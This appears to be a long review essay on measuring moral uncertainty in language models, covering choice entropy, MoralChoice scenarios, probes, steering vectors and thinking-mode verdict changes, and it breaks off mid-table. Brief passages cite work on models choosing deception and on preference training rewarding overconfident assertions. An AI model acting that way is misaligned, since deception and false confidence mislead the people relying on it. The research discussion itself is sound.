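A researcher who used only the first order would think that the letter-following model strongly favoured pushing. Averaging over both orders corrects that mistake but gives the model the same average as the evenly split one. The last column distinguishes the two, because the letter-following model puts nearly all its probability on the same letter in both orders, whichever action that letter stands for.

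The two entropy columns differ by an amount that measures how much the answer depends on the form of the question:

$$H(\text{average}) = \text{average } H + \text{disagreement between question forms}$$

Scherrer and colleagues report both parts. They call the average entropy within question forms QF-E, and they subtract the disagreement from 1 to get a consistency score, QF-C. The letter-following model has a disagreement of 0.71, so its consistency is only 0.29. The study used six question forms, combining three wordings with two option orders. One wording asked for "A" or "B", another asked the model to repeat the action it chose, and the third asked it to compare the two actions.

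Inconsistency may still be a sign that a dilemma's options are closely matched, though the 2023 results offer little support for this. Suppose the label "A" adds 3 to the log-odds of an option in every question. If the model has no moral preference, this produces the 95% and 5% in the table. If it has a strong preference for one action, worth 6 on the same scale, it will choose that action at least 95% of the time in both orders. The bias would then change verdicts only where the moral preference is weak. In the 2023 survey, however, a model's consistency was about the same on clear scenarios as on ambiguous ones, so inconsistency there looks more like a general trait of a model.

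### The 2023 survey of 28 models

Scherrer and colleagues built MoralChoice, a collection of moral scenarios that later researchers have reused. Each scenario has a short description and two possible actions, and draws on ten everyday moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not break your promises". In one of the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, a driver approaching a pedestrian who is crossing the road can either slow down or speed up and hit them. In one of the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die.

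They gave both sets to 28 models, 12 of them open-source. Most models strongly favoured the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and spread their probability across the options in the ambiguous ones. We would expect this if choice entropy rises with moral difficulty.

Six of the smallest models gave uncertain answers even in the clear scenarios, for two reasons. Three small OpenAI models gave fairly certain answers within each question form, but the answers changed with the order and wording, like those of the letter-following model in the table. One small Google model and two from BigScience, an open research project, gave answers that were consistent across forms but uncertain in every one. Entropy computed only from the averaged probabilities would not show this difference.

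Seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2, went against the trend on the ambiguous set. Their entropy averaged 0.7 bits, equivalent to roughly an 80/20 split, so they were confident only by comparison with the other models. The average doesn't establish that a typical scenario had an 80/20 split, because a model that was evenly split on 70% of the scenarios and certain about the remaining 30% would have the same average.

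Four of these models, GPT-4, the two Claude versions and PaLM 2, also agreed closely with one another. Across the ambiguous scenarios, the correlations between their choice probabilities were all at least 0.75, while none of the four had a correlation above 0.28 with any model in the mostly open-source group. All four strongly favoured refusing to help the mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences gave these models leanings that carried over to ambiguous cases. That is plausible, but preference training can't be the only way to get a lopsided split, because the seven also include Flan-T5-XL, an open model that Google trained on academic tasks and not on human preferences.

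### Newer models

Shaw and colleagues reused both scenario sets with GPT-4.1 and three small open models. They measured the average probability of following a moral rule when one action follows it and the other breaks it, averaged over both option orders. Some of their tests put a short, morally irrelevant story before the scenario:

| Model | Ambiguous, no story | Clear, no story | Clear, neutral story | Clear, unpleasant story |
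|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.8% | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.1% | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.9% | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

These probabilities are averages, so they give only an upper limit on the entropy. The average entropy of a set of scenarios can't exceed the entropy of the average probability. Without a story, average entropy on the clear set is therefore at most 0.02 bits for GPT-4.1 and at most 0.23 even for Llama. The limit is almost useless for the ambiguous set. GPT-4.1's 70.9% could come from a 71/29 split in every scenario, which would mean 0.87 bits, or from complete certainty in every scenario, with the model choosing the rule in 71% of them, which would mean 0 bits. The study shows that newer models are nearly certain about clear cases, but not how uncertain they are about hard ones.

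*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measures entropy directly in newer models, but on a different kind of moral question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models chose between five verdicts, which blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or declined to judge. On a random 200 of the posts, they sampled 15 answers per model and divided the entropy by its maximum, so that 0 means complete certainty and 1 an even spread over all five verdicts. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.055, Qwen2.5-72B 0.093 and DeepSeek V3 0.157.

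These figures look much smaller than those from 2023, but temperature alone could explain most of the apparent change. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled at a temperature of 0.4, which turns a two-way split that is 80/20 at a temperature of 1 into about 97/3. That split has a score of roughly 0.08 on their scale, and the four averages lie on either side of that value. The two studies together therefore don't show that models have become more certain since 2023. All four models are also several generations old.

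The entropy scores reflect something stable about individual posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model rewrite each post in ways meant to preserve the conflict, for example by retelling it in the third person or adding a line of self-defence, and checked whether the verdict flipped. They computed entropy from 14 of the 15 answers and used the remaining one as the original verdict, so that the same random draw couldn't inflate both measurements. The correlation between entropy and verdict flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. According to their statistical model, the chance of a flip was 15 to 25% for a post with an entropy score of 0.05 and 35 to 55% for a post with a score of 0.4, depending on the language model.

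However, a model with low entropy could still change its verdicts when the prompt was rearranged. On 100 unaltered posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the instructions from the user's message to the system message, a separate place for a developer's standing instructions. GPT-4.1 had the lowest entropy of the four models and disagreed with itself only 3.9% of the time when the prompt stayed the same. After the move, it changed 39% of its verdicts, compared with 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Entropy measured with one fixed prompt would have made the two models look about equally settled.

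### Irrelevant stories and clear cases

The stories in Shaw and colleagues' experiment came from a psychological database of short texts that people had rated as pleasant or unpleasant. In one unpleasant story, the reader is waiting at a train station when a drunk man who smells of urine grabs their sleeve, and in a pleasant one the reader has a quiet Saturday breakfast. After the story, the prompt continues with "Later," and then the moral scenario. Shaw and colleagues left out stories that taught a moral lesson or described something that might excuse someone from a duty, such as a death in the family.

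After an unpleasant story, Llama's probability of following the rule in clear scenarios fell from 96.2% to 66.5%, closer to its 56.1% on the ambiguous set. The scenarios were still clear, with choices such as stopping for a pedestrian or running them over, but they would look like hard dilemmas to a researcher who knew only the probability.

Unpleasantness accounts for only part of the drop. A neutral story lowered Llama's figure to 75.7% and a pleasant one to 74.7%, so any long preamble seems to disrupt this small model. The emotional effect is clearer in Qwen3, where a neutral story made almost no difference to the figure and an unpleasant one lowered it by about 12 points. In a test on only 50 scenarios, Qwen3 kept to the rule after unpleasant stories 88% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it. GPT-4.1's figure barely changed in any condition.

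On ambiguous scenarios, the unpleasant stories shifted the averages by less than five points in every model. This is a little surprising, since choices between closely matched options ought to be easier to shift. A story may have moved choices towards the rule in some scenarios and away from it in others, so that the changes cancelled out in the average.

### Self-driving cars and dropout

Kwon and colleagues measured entropy on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will hit one of two groups, and the model chooses which. They tested 32 open models on 9,000 scenarios, 1,000 for each of nine contrasts, such as more people against fewer, young against old, humans against pets, and swerving against staying on course.

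Confidence varied more between models than between contrasts. Most Gemma models were confident about nearly everything, while Llama models were confident about rather little. This weakens the case for entropy as a marker of conflict, because such a marker should depend mostly on the dilemma. People in the original experiment strongly preferred to save more lives but were divided over whether to swerve or stay on course, whereas most of the models were about equally confident on both contrasts.

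Kwon and colleagues then tried to make the models less sure by using *dropout*, which randomly disables parts of a network. Developers normally use it during training to stop a network from relying too heavily on a few connections, but the researchers applied it while the models were answering. They disabled 5% or 10% of the attention weights, which determine how much the network draws on each earlier token.

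To see what changed, they split the total entropy in the same way as in the letter example, but over scenarios instead of question forms:

$$\text{total entropy} = \text{average entropy within scenarios} + \text{mutual information}$$

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the model's average probability over all scenarios, and mutual information measures how much its probabilities differ from one scenario to the next. If a model gives "Case 1" a probability of 90% in each of two scenarios, the total is 0.47 bits, all of it within scenarios. If it gives "Case 1" 90% in one scenario and 10% in the other, the total rises to 1 bit. The model is just as sure about each scenario as before, so the entropy within scenarios is still 0.47 bits, and the other 0.53 bits are mutual information.

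The actual results followed this pattern, with dropout raising total entropy and mutual information but leaving the average entropy within scenarios almost unchanged. Only the entropy within scenarios measures how confident a model is about a given scenario, yet Kwon and colleagues present their findings as a reason to reduce models' confidence in complex moral scenarios. Since the probabilities are for the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2", dropout may have weakened a preference for one label and let the content of the scenarios have more influence on the choice.

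That would also help explain why 24 of the 32 models moved closer to average human preferences across the nine contrasts with 10% dropout. A model's choices can become more like people's without the model becoming more hesitant. The distance from human preferences fell from 0.70 to 0.55 for Llama 3.1 70B, but rose from 1.17 to 1.29 for the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

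Preference training can turn a mild majority view into near certainty. In a common version, raters compare pairs of answers, their choices become reward scores, and training looks for a model that earns high scores without straying too far from where it started. For two verdicts, the ideal result is:

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(B)}{P_{\text{new}}(A)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(B)}{P_{\text{old}}(A)} \times e^{(r_B - r_A)/\beta}$$

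Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward scores, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose the model begins with a 50/50 split and 60% of raters prefer verdict B. The usual scoring method makes $r_B - r_A$ equal to $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. If $\beta$ is 1, the new model reproduces the raters' 60/40 split. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, about 58 to 1, and the model gives B 98% of the time.

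The entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0.12 bits, although 40% of the raters still disagree and nobody has offered a new argument. Real training works on whole answers and seldom reaches this ideal, but the example shows that a technical setting can determine whether a model looks torn.

Raters may also reward confidence itself. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that they tend to mark down answers that admit uncertainty, which would push models towards firm assertions on every subject, but it does not measure the effect.

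Shaw and colleagues directly compared three models' answers to moral questions before and after post-training, though only for the clear scenarios. The average probability of following the rule rose from 72% to 98% for Gemma, from 72% to 96% for Llama and from 65% to 98% for Qwen3, so the sharper probabilities favoured the right answer here. Some of the change may have nothing to do with morality, since a model that has only learned to predict text may not answer a multiple-choice question with a letter.

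Questions in other subjects have correct answers, so researchers can check whether models become more certain than they should. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compares Pythia, a base model, with Dolly, an instruction-tuned version of it. On questions about cause and effect, average entropy was 1.32 for Pythia and 0.92 for Dolly, where random guessing would give 1.39. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.13 to 0.36. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also finds that confidence matches accuracy less closely in instruction-tuned models than in base models, and attributes this to post-training.

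*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raised the probability of the models' incorrect answers as well as their correct ones. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so we can't tell whether training has made a model more confident in a right choice or a wrong one.

None of these comparisons covers ambiguous moral scenarios, so the claim that post-training made GPT-4 and Claude put more probability on one choice is still an inference, though a reasonable one. A direct test would give the MoralChoice scenarios to the base and final versions of one model and measure entropy within each question form.

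A model that gives one choice nearly all the probability may also have information about the other side. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an experiment with 20 opinion-survey questions and, for each question, five personas (descriptions of a person to imitate). The model answered each of the 100 combinations 50 times. In 57 of them it gave the same answer every time, and the average entropy was 9% of the maximum. In another test, it was supposed to split its answers 30/70 between two options, but almost always gave a single answer instead. As the title suggests, a model may be able to describe a divided public even when its own answers don't vary. Likewise, a model that always refuses to push the stranger may be able to state the case for pushing him.

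### Ambiguity and conflict

The comparison between low-ambiguity and high-ambiguity scenarios is also an imperfect test for conflict. Scherrer and colleagues call a scenario highly ambiguous when neither action is clearly preferable. That includes clashes between important principles, but also questions that divide people, questions with too few facts, and choices where little depends on the answer. It excludes some real conflicts, such as the transplant case, because almost everyone gives the same answer.

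The two sets also differ in how Scherrer and colleagues made them. For the low-ambiguity set, GPT-4 wrote scenarios that paired a good action with a bad one, and three annotators judged each scenario. Only those with a clearly preferred action stayed in. For the high-ambiguity set, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios with two potentially bad actions, and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, produced many more in the same style. The researchers removed duplicates and incoherent examples, but no annotators checked that the remaining scenarios were hard to decide. When entropy is higher on the second set, the cause could be moral conflict, or it could be the absence of a good option or the different style of writing. (Text-davinci-003 was also one of the seven models with unusually low entropy on the ambiguous set, so it was answering questions that it had largely written itself.)

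The Reddit results show that uncertainty can arise without much of a dilemma. In one post, the narrator had questioned his girlfriend's request for Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models answered that no one was at fault. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", all three blamed him instead. Across the whole collection, "no one at fault" was the least stable verdict and changed in 54% of the rewritten versions, compared with 9% for "other party at fault". Some of these posts no doubt involve serious obligations on both sides, but in others the considerations are so weak that a slight change of tone changes the verdict.

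Entropy may partly reflect how much people disagree. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that choice entropy on multiple-choice questions correlates strongly with the uncertainty of groups of people, even though the models and the groups rarely choose the same answer. A model could acquire this pattern by learning which questions divide the people who write about them. The self-driving car results suggest otherwise, since most models were no more confident about saving more lives than about swerving. Whether entropy follows human disagreement may depend heavily on the questions and the model.

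The control that psychologists use with people would help most here. It is a matched scenario, told the same way but without the conflict. None of these four studies of moral scenarios gives models one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's method is close, but they change how the scenario is told and keep the conflict.

It would not be hard to write a version of the dying mother scenario without the moral conflict. The mother could be in the same pain but want to live, while another relative asks for help in ending her life. Respect for her wishes and the prohibition on killing would then both favour refusing. A researcher could present both versions in every question form and compare their entropies within each form. As in Białek and De Neys's experiments, the most informative result would be that a model favours refusing in both versions but is less certain in the original.

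For models that are nearly certain, the odds would be a better measure than entropy. If a model refuses with a probability of 99.9% in the control and 99% in the original, its entropy is only 0.07 bits higher in the original, but its odds of refusing fall about tenfold, from 999:1 to 99:1. A tenfold fall near an even split, from 10:1 to 1:1, would raise entropy by 0.56 bits. A few dozen sampled answers would probably not reveal the difference between 99.9% and 99%, so this test needs access to token probabilities.

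## Whether opposed moral considerations compete inside the network

A model that splits its probability between two verdicts may represent both the lives to be saved and the harm to the victim, or it may represent neither and be guessing. The probabilities look the same in both cases, so researchers have searched models' internal activations for the two considerations. One team also tested whether disagreement inside the network is associated with inconsistent answers. It found a weak association, but the disagreement may have little to do with morality.

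### Training a probe

The main tool is the linear probe, which classifies a text from a weighted sum of the activations. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. The researcher collects texts with known labels, such as actions that people have judged acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The network processes each text, and the researcher records the activations at one layer, often at the last token. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this gives a list of roughly 4,000 numbers, $h$.
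3. A training program looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that bring the probe's output $p$ close to 1 for one label and close to 0 for the other.
4. The researcher tests the finished probe on new texts.

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The network stays the same throughout. If the probe does well in step 4, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the label, but the probe may be relying on something that is only correlated with the label. For example, if the unacceptable actions in the collection mention weapons more often, a probe can score well by detecting weapons.

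Nor does high accuracy show that the network uses the information when it answers, a point that *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) also makes. To test for use, researchers turn to *activation steering*. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the researcher adds a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model is working on its answer:

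$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. If the answers change as expected from the label, and random directions of the same size don't have that effect, later layers probably respond to the property. The direction $v$ can also come from other methods, such as subtracting the average activations for one set of texts from those for another.

### A score for disagreement between probes

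Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, used two probes to measure conflict. Their texts came from ETHICS, a benchmark with separate sets of short scenarios for deontology, utilitarianism and three other approaches to ethics. They trained one probe on the deontology set and another on the utilitarianism set, about 90% of the way through the network, and combined the two outputs for each scenario into a conflict score:

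$$C = |p_d - p_u| \times \min(c_d, c_u), \qquad c = 2|p - 0.5|$$

The outputs of the deontology and utilitarianism probes are $p_d$ and $p_u$. The confidence $c$ of each probe is 0 when its output is 0.5 and 1 when its output is 0 or 1. Multiplying by the smaller confidence keeps the score low when either probe is unsure:

| $p_d$ | $p_u$ | Difference | $c_d$ | $c_u$ | Conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
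| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.4 | 0.29 × 0.4 = 0.12 |

In the last row both probes favour the same label, yet the score is higher than in the second row, where they favour different labels. Two probes that favour the same label can never score above 0.125, so a higher score means they disagree, but a score of 0.125 or lower can occur whether or not they agree.

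To see whether the score predicts inconsistent answers, Xu and his co-authors took scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of the scores, sampled ten answers to each at a temperature of 1.2, and computed the choice entropy. Entropy was higher in the high-scoring group in all three models they tested:

| Model | Scenarios analysed | Correlation between conflict score and entropy | 95% interval |
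|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 0.362 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 200 | 0.290 | 0.16 to 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62 | 0.317 | 0.07 to 0.53 |

Correlations of this size account for 8% to 13% of the variation in entropy. They would probably be smaller across all scenarios, because leaving out the middle half of the scores tends to inflate a correlation. Filtering for valid answers also removed 138 of the 200 scenarios for Mistral and Llama. Of the 62 left for Llama, 29 had no probe conflict and no variation in the answers, so its result depends heavily on a contrast between very easy cases and the rest.

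### What the two probes detect

After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues reported further checks that weaken its main claim. When they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' outputs for the two versions correlated poorly, so the probes were relying partly on the benchmark's phrasing. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether a model preferred option A or option B but did not make its ethical judgements more accurate. The researchers also had not controlled for difficulty. A confusing or ambiguous scenario could make the probes disagree and the answers vary without either causing the other.

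The training data suggest that the two probes' outputs also aren't comparable, which would help explain the steering result. The question in the deontology prompts is whether something should occur, while the question in the utilitarianism prompts is which of two situations is preferable, with the more pleasant one randomly labeled A or B. An output of 0.9 therefore means roughly "this should occur" from the deontology probe, but "A is the more pleasant of the two" from the utilitarianism probe. If one probe outputs 0.9 and the other 0.2, those are not opposite judgments of the same action.

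On any scenario, at least one of the two probes is also being applied to a type of question it wasn't trained on. The confidence terms in the formula should guard against this, but the study's own results suggest that they don't. Probes stayed confident when tested on other datasets, even where they did little better than chance. For example, a probe trained on commonsense morality classified only 51% of the justice scenarios correctly.

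Many of the scenarios are not dilemmas. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) reproduces a deontology item in which someone who has to fold the towels objects that the towels make them itchy. Items like this involve no clash of weighty moral principles, so such a clash can't explain a high conflict score on them. The correlation with entropy appeared in three models, but difficulty, wording and mismatched labels could explain it without any moral conflict.

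### Dilemmas and moral foundations

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined real clashes. It drew on moral foundations theory, a psychological account in which moral judgement rests on several distinct concerns, or foundations. For each of six foundations (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity), Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to tell moral sentences from neutral ones of similar length and topic. He then trained 15 more probes, one for every pair of foundations, to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences. In one dilemma that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony.

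If a network handles such a dilemma by combining what it encodes about care and authority, the direction for the dilemma should overlap with the directions for those two foundations. Reblitz-Richardson scaled each dilemma direction to length 1 and measured how much of its squared length fell within the plane of its two foundations. For example, a direction that extends 0.3 along one axis of the plane and 0.2 along the other has an overlap of 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13, with the remaining 0.87 outside the plane.

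The overlap averaged 0.118 for a dilemma's own pair of foundations and 0.044 for unrelated pairs. These figures use the layer with the greatest overlap for each dilemma, which inflates them, but averaging over all layers still gives 0.091 and 0.039. A larger model and one with a different architecture showed the same pattern. The two foundations contributed almost equally to the overlap, and about 88% of each dilemma direction lay outside the plane they span.

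Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the moral tension itself before any choice between the two sides. The experiment can't establish that order, because all three models were base models, which have had no post-training, and he never asked them for a verdict. The nurse in the example has also already made her choice.

A simpler explanation for the equal contributions is that a text about a nurse, a protocol and a suffering patient concerns both authority and care, whether or not the two conflict. If the nurse could relieve the patient's pain by following the protocol, the directions for both foundations might well overlap with that text too. The experiment compared all the dilemmas with neutral sentences, so it cannot separate the presence of two moral topics from a conflict between them. It needed controls without a conflict, like those psychologists use.

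The 88% is no better as evidence of a special code for conflict. Reblitz-Richardson attributes it partly to features of conflict, such as trade-offs, and partly to style, because the dilemmas are little stories while the texts for single foundations are plain statements. A separate check in the same paper suggests that a large remainder is normal. He estimated the direction for each foundation again from an independent set of short scenarios, and compared it with the direction for the same foundation from his own sentences. The cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.07 and 0.21. Squaring these values gives an overlap of at most 4%. So even "care" in one set of texts lies more than 95% outside "care" in another. (This check used the larger model and a different way of computing directions, so the comparison is rough.)

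The study supports the more modest claim that when these models process a dilemma, their activations contain traces of the particular moral topics in it.

### Rules, consequences and steering

Shi asked whether a network separates how a moral question is framed from its correct answer. She used the same kinds of scenario with two types of question. In rule-framed questions, she stated a social rule and asked whether the action was acceptable given that rule. In consequence-framed questions, she asked whether the action was acceptable considering its effects on those involved. The correct answer was "acceptable" for half the questions of each type.

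One probe learned to detect the framing and another to detect the correct answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, scores along the framing direction had a correlation of 0.90 with the framing and 0.03 with the answer, while scores along the answer direction had a correlation of 0.86 with the answer and 0.02 with the framing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave similar results. Much of this separation comes from the balanced design. Framing doesn't predict the answer in these data, so training a probe on one does little to make it detect the other.

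One test used ten hand-written pairs of questions in which the two framings called for opposite answers. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a rare medicine for two patients, a child of 10 and a 70-year-old who was on the waiting list first. The question is whether it is acceptable to give the dose to the 70-year-old. The correct answer is "acceptable" under the rule of first come, first served, but "unacceptable" given that treating the child would save about 60 more years of life.

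Shi steered Qwen along the framing direction while it answered. Its accuracy on the ten rule-framed questions rose from 40% to 70% because three answers flipped. On the ten consequence-framed questions, accuracy stayed at 80% and no answer flipped, although the log-odds moved towards "acceptable" by 2.61 on average. She argues that this difference rules out a general push towards "acceptable".

A general push could produce the same result. If the other nine pairs have the same labels as the doctor's, pushing the model towards "acceptable" would correct its mistakes on rule-framed questions. It would also push the model away from correct answers on consequence-framed questions, but none of those answers would flip if the model had been confident enough in them. Shi mentions this ceiling effect, and also reports that the same steering raised the odds of "acceptable" for every combination of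 framing and correct answer in the main test set.

The samples are also very small, so the difference between three flips out of ten and none could easily be chance. Shi's 95% interval for the 70% figure runs from 35% to 91%. The paper gives an average shift of +2.0 in its main steering results but −1.1 in its layer-by-layer results for what appears to be the same intervention on rule-framed questions with the answer "acceptable".

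The framing direction may also reflect little more than wording. On questions like those in training, the probe was always right, but so was a classifier that only counted words. On 32 items with new phrasings, the probe got 59% right, which is not clearly better than guessing, while a hand-made keyword list got 75%. Removing the direction from the activations had almost no effect on the model's judgements. When prompts favoured neither framing, a model's position along the direction did not predict which style of reasoning it used (r = −0.056). Shi therefore claims only that models are sensitive to how someone frames a moral question.

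Steering along moral directions can work. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built a direction for each of five moral foundations in 14 models. They took the average activations for scenarios about a foundation and subtracted the average for other scenarios. Adding a direction predictably shifted the models' answers on matters related to its foundation. A difference in data may explain why steering failed for Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, since a direction built from scenarios about loyalty, for example, is less likely to pick up a preference for option A.

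### Rival theories and a shared direction

If two directions represent rival moral considerations, adding one should strengthen that consideration in the answer and weaken the other. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tested this with Kantian deontology, which is based on duty, and act utilitarianism, which is based on outcomes. (Xu is also the first author of the conflict-score study.) For each theory, they recorded a model's activations under two instructions, one to apply the theory and a neutral one to decide and explain why. They used the difference as the theory's steering vector. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 1 on how far it applied each theory.

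Asking for a theory in words raised that theory's score and lowered the other's in all three models, with a gap of at least three-quarters of a point between the two changes. The steering vectors moved both scores the same way. Even at the strongest dose in the main experiment, using the Kantian vector instead of the utilitarian one made a difference of at most a few hundredths of a point. The two vectors often produced the same answer word for word.

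Simple algebra shows what happened. Any two vectors can be split into a part they share, $s$, and a part on which they differ, $d$:

$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d$$

The differing part made up only 5 to 8% of the squared length of each vector, so the cosine between the two theories' vectors was 0.84 to 0.90. The shared part pointed in much the same direction as the vector for an instruction to apply an ethical framework without naming one. A researcher who added the "Kantian" vector was therefore mostly adding a direction for ethical theory in general.

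The same method did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so it can distinguish competing framings when their vectors have less in common. Xu and Sun point out that Shi's study had no competing framing as a control. Their own result shows that a vector named for one theory can pass the usual comparison with random vectors without controlling that theory in particular. It does not show that the models confuse the two theories, since the models applied either one on request.

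*Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) makes the most explicit claim of rival pathways. Each layer of a typical language model has attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens, followed by a larger set of units that process it further. Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci looked for layers where the same attention heads carried information relevant to both deontology and utilitarianism but fed different units for each. There, they weakened the signal from the shared heads to the units for one theory. They report that the model then reasoned more often in terms of the other.

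Yuan and colleagues picked units whose weights aligned with the model's output weights for the word "deontology" or "utilitarianism". They then counted an answer as deontological if it named only deontology, and as utilitarian if it named only utilitarianism. Weakening the "deontology" units could easily make that word rarer without changing how the model weighs a rule against an outcome. They also report a human evaluation in favour of their method, but their main measures concern the name that a model gives its reasoning. A test of whether moral considerations compete would also have to measure the model's verdicts.

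### One decision with two inputs

Suppose that better experiments did find a direction for lives saved and another for harm to the victim, and that steering along either one changed the verdict. This would still be compatible with a single process. Imagine a network that adds the two considerations together in one step to get the log-odds of acting:

| Version | Lives saved | Harm to the victim | Sum | Probability of acting | Probability of acting without the input for lives |
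|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict dilemma | +2 | −2 | 0 | 50% | 12% |
| No-conflict control | −2 | −2 | −4 | 2% | 12% |

Probes could read both inputs from this network, and their readings would point in opposite directions for the dilemma and in the same direction for the control. Choice entropy would be 1 bit for the dilemma and about 0.13 bits for the control. Internal disagreement would therefore predict inconsistent answers, even though the network makes only one calculation. Gürçay and Baron give a similar account of human moral judgement.

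Separate directions are also very common in language models. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for properties such as tense, topic and grammatical number to compare with his moral probes. All reached perfect accuracy at some layer, and their directions were almost perpendicular to one another. This does not imply that the network has one process for tense and another for topic. We would need evidence of one response that a later computation can revise before speaking of an intuitive and a deliberative process.

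A network's layers run in a fixed order, so a researcher could look for an early response and a later one. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the deontology probe of Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan was most accurate at layer 30 of 80. In Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, the utilitarianism probe leveled off later than the others. But the utilitarianism questions require comparing two situations, which may take more layers whatever the subject, so these results do not establish that a quick moral rule comes before a slower calculation of consequences. And Shi found that the directions for framing and for the correct answer were both recoverable at virtually every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

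A better test of competition, based on the last column of the table, would be to weaken the signal for lives saved in both a dilemma and its no-conflict control. If the network weighs that signal against harm to the victim, the model should become less likely to act in the dilemma (from 50% to 12% in the example) and more likely to act in the control (from 2% to 12%). A general push towards refusing, or towards option B, would make the model less likely to act in both.

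## Whether verdicts change when a model reasons first

If a model has a quick response that slower reasoning can revise, its verdicts with and without reasoning should sometimes differ. Giving a model the same dilemma in instant mode and in thinking mode is the nearest equivalent of the two-response design used with people. One experiment in *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) similarly varies models' reasoning effort in place of the deadlines and forced delays that psychologists impose on people judging whether someone broke a rule.

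### Two separate runs

A person in the two-response design remembers the first answer while working on the second. A model's instant-mode and thinking-mode answers come from separate runs that start from the same prompt, so the thinking-mode answer can't be a revision of the instant one. It may not involve much reconsideration either, since a reasoning trace can open with a verdict and go on to defend it.

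Separate runs can also disagree by chance. If a model gives a verdict with probability $p$ in instant mode and $q$ in thinking mode, the chance that two single answers differ is:

$$P(\text{flip}) = p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

Suppose reasoning has no effect at all, so that $p$ and $q$ are equal. A model with a 70/30 split will still flip 42% of the time. Researchers can reduce this noise by collecting several answers in each mode and comparing the majorities, but that doesn't help much when the model is close to evenly split:

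| Split in both modes | Flips between single answers | Flips between majorities of three |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% |
| 70/30 | 42% | 34% |
| 90/10 | 18% | 5% |
| 99/1 | 2% | Under 0.1% |

Comparing majorities can also hide a real effect. If reasoning moves a model from a 95/5 split between verdicts to 60/40, about two-thirds of such comparisons will show no change in the majority verdict. Token probabilities would show the shift, and *Think Before You Lie* (2026) uses them to compare immediate and reasoned choices between honesty and deception.

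### Five models in both modes

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 scenarios to five models, three times in each thinking mode. Of the 3,000 attempts, 2,963 produced a usable answer. The scenarios were 15 trolley-type problems, 25 cases based on moral foundations theory, 10 applied dilemmas such as predictive policing, 10 stories in two wordings each, and 10 stories in three versions each, with different people in each version. Madur wrote the scenarios and did not collect human ratings of their difficulty.

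The prompt asked for a yes-or-no judgement, a confidence rating from 1 to 5, a choice of ethical framework from six options, and then two or three sentences of reasoning. A model that followed this order in instant mode gave its verdict before writing any reasons. Each model used the same weights in both modes, with only the reasoning setting changed. Gemini 3 Flash used minimal reasoning in instant mode because its provider offers no way to switch reasoning off completely.

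Madur then compared the majority answers in the two modes:

| Model | Average reasoning tokens in thinking mode | Verdict flips | Changes in the framework named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
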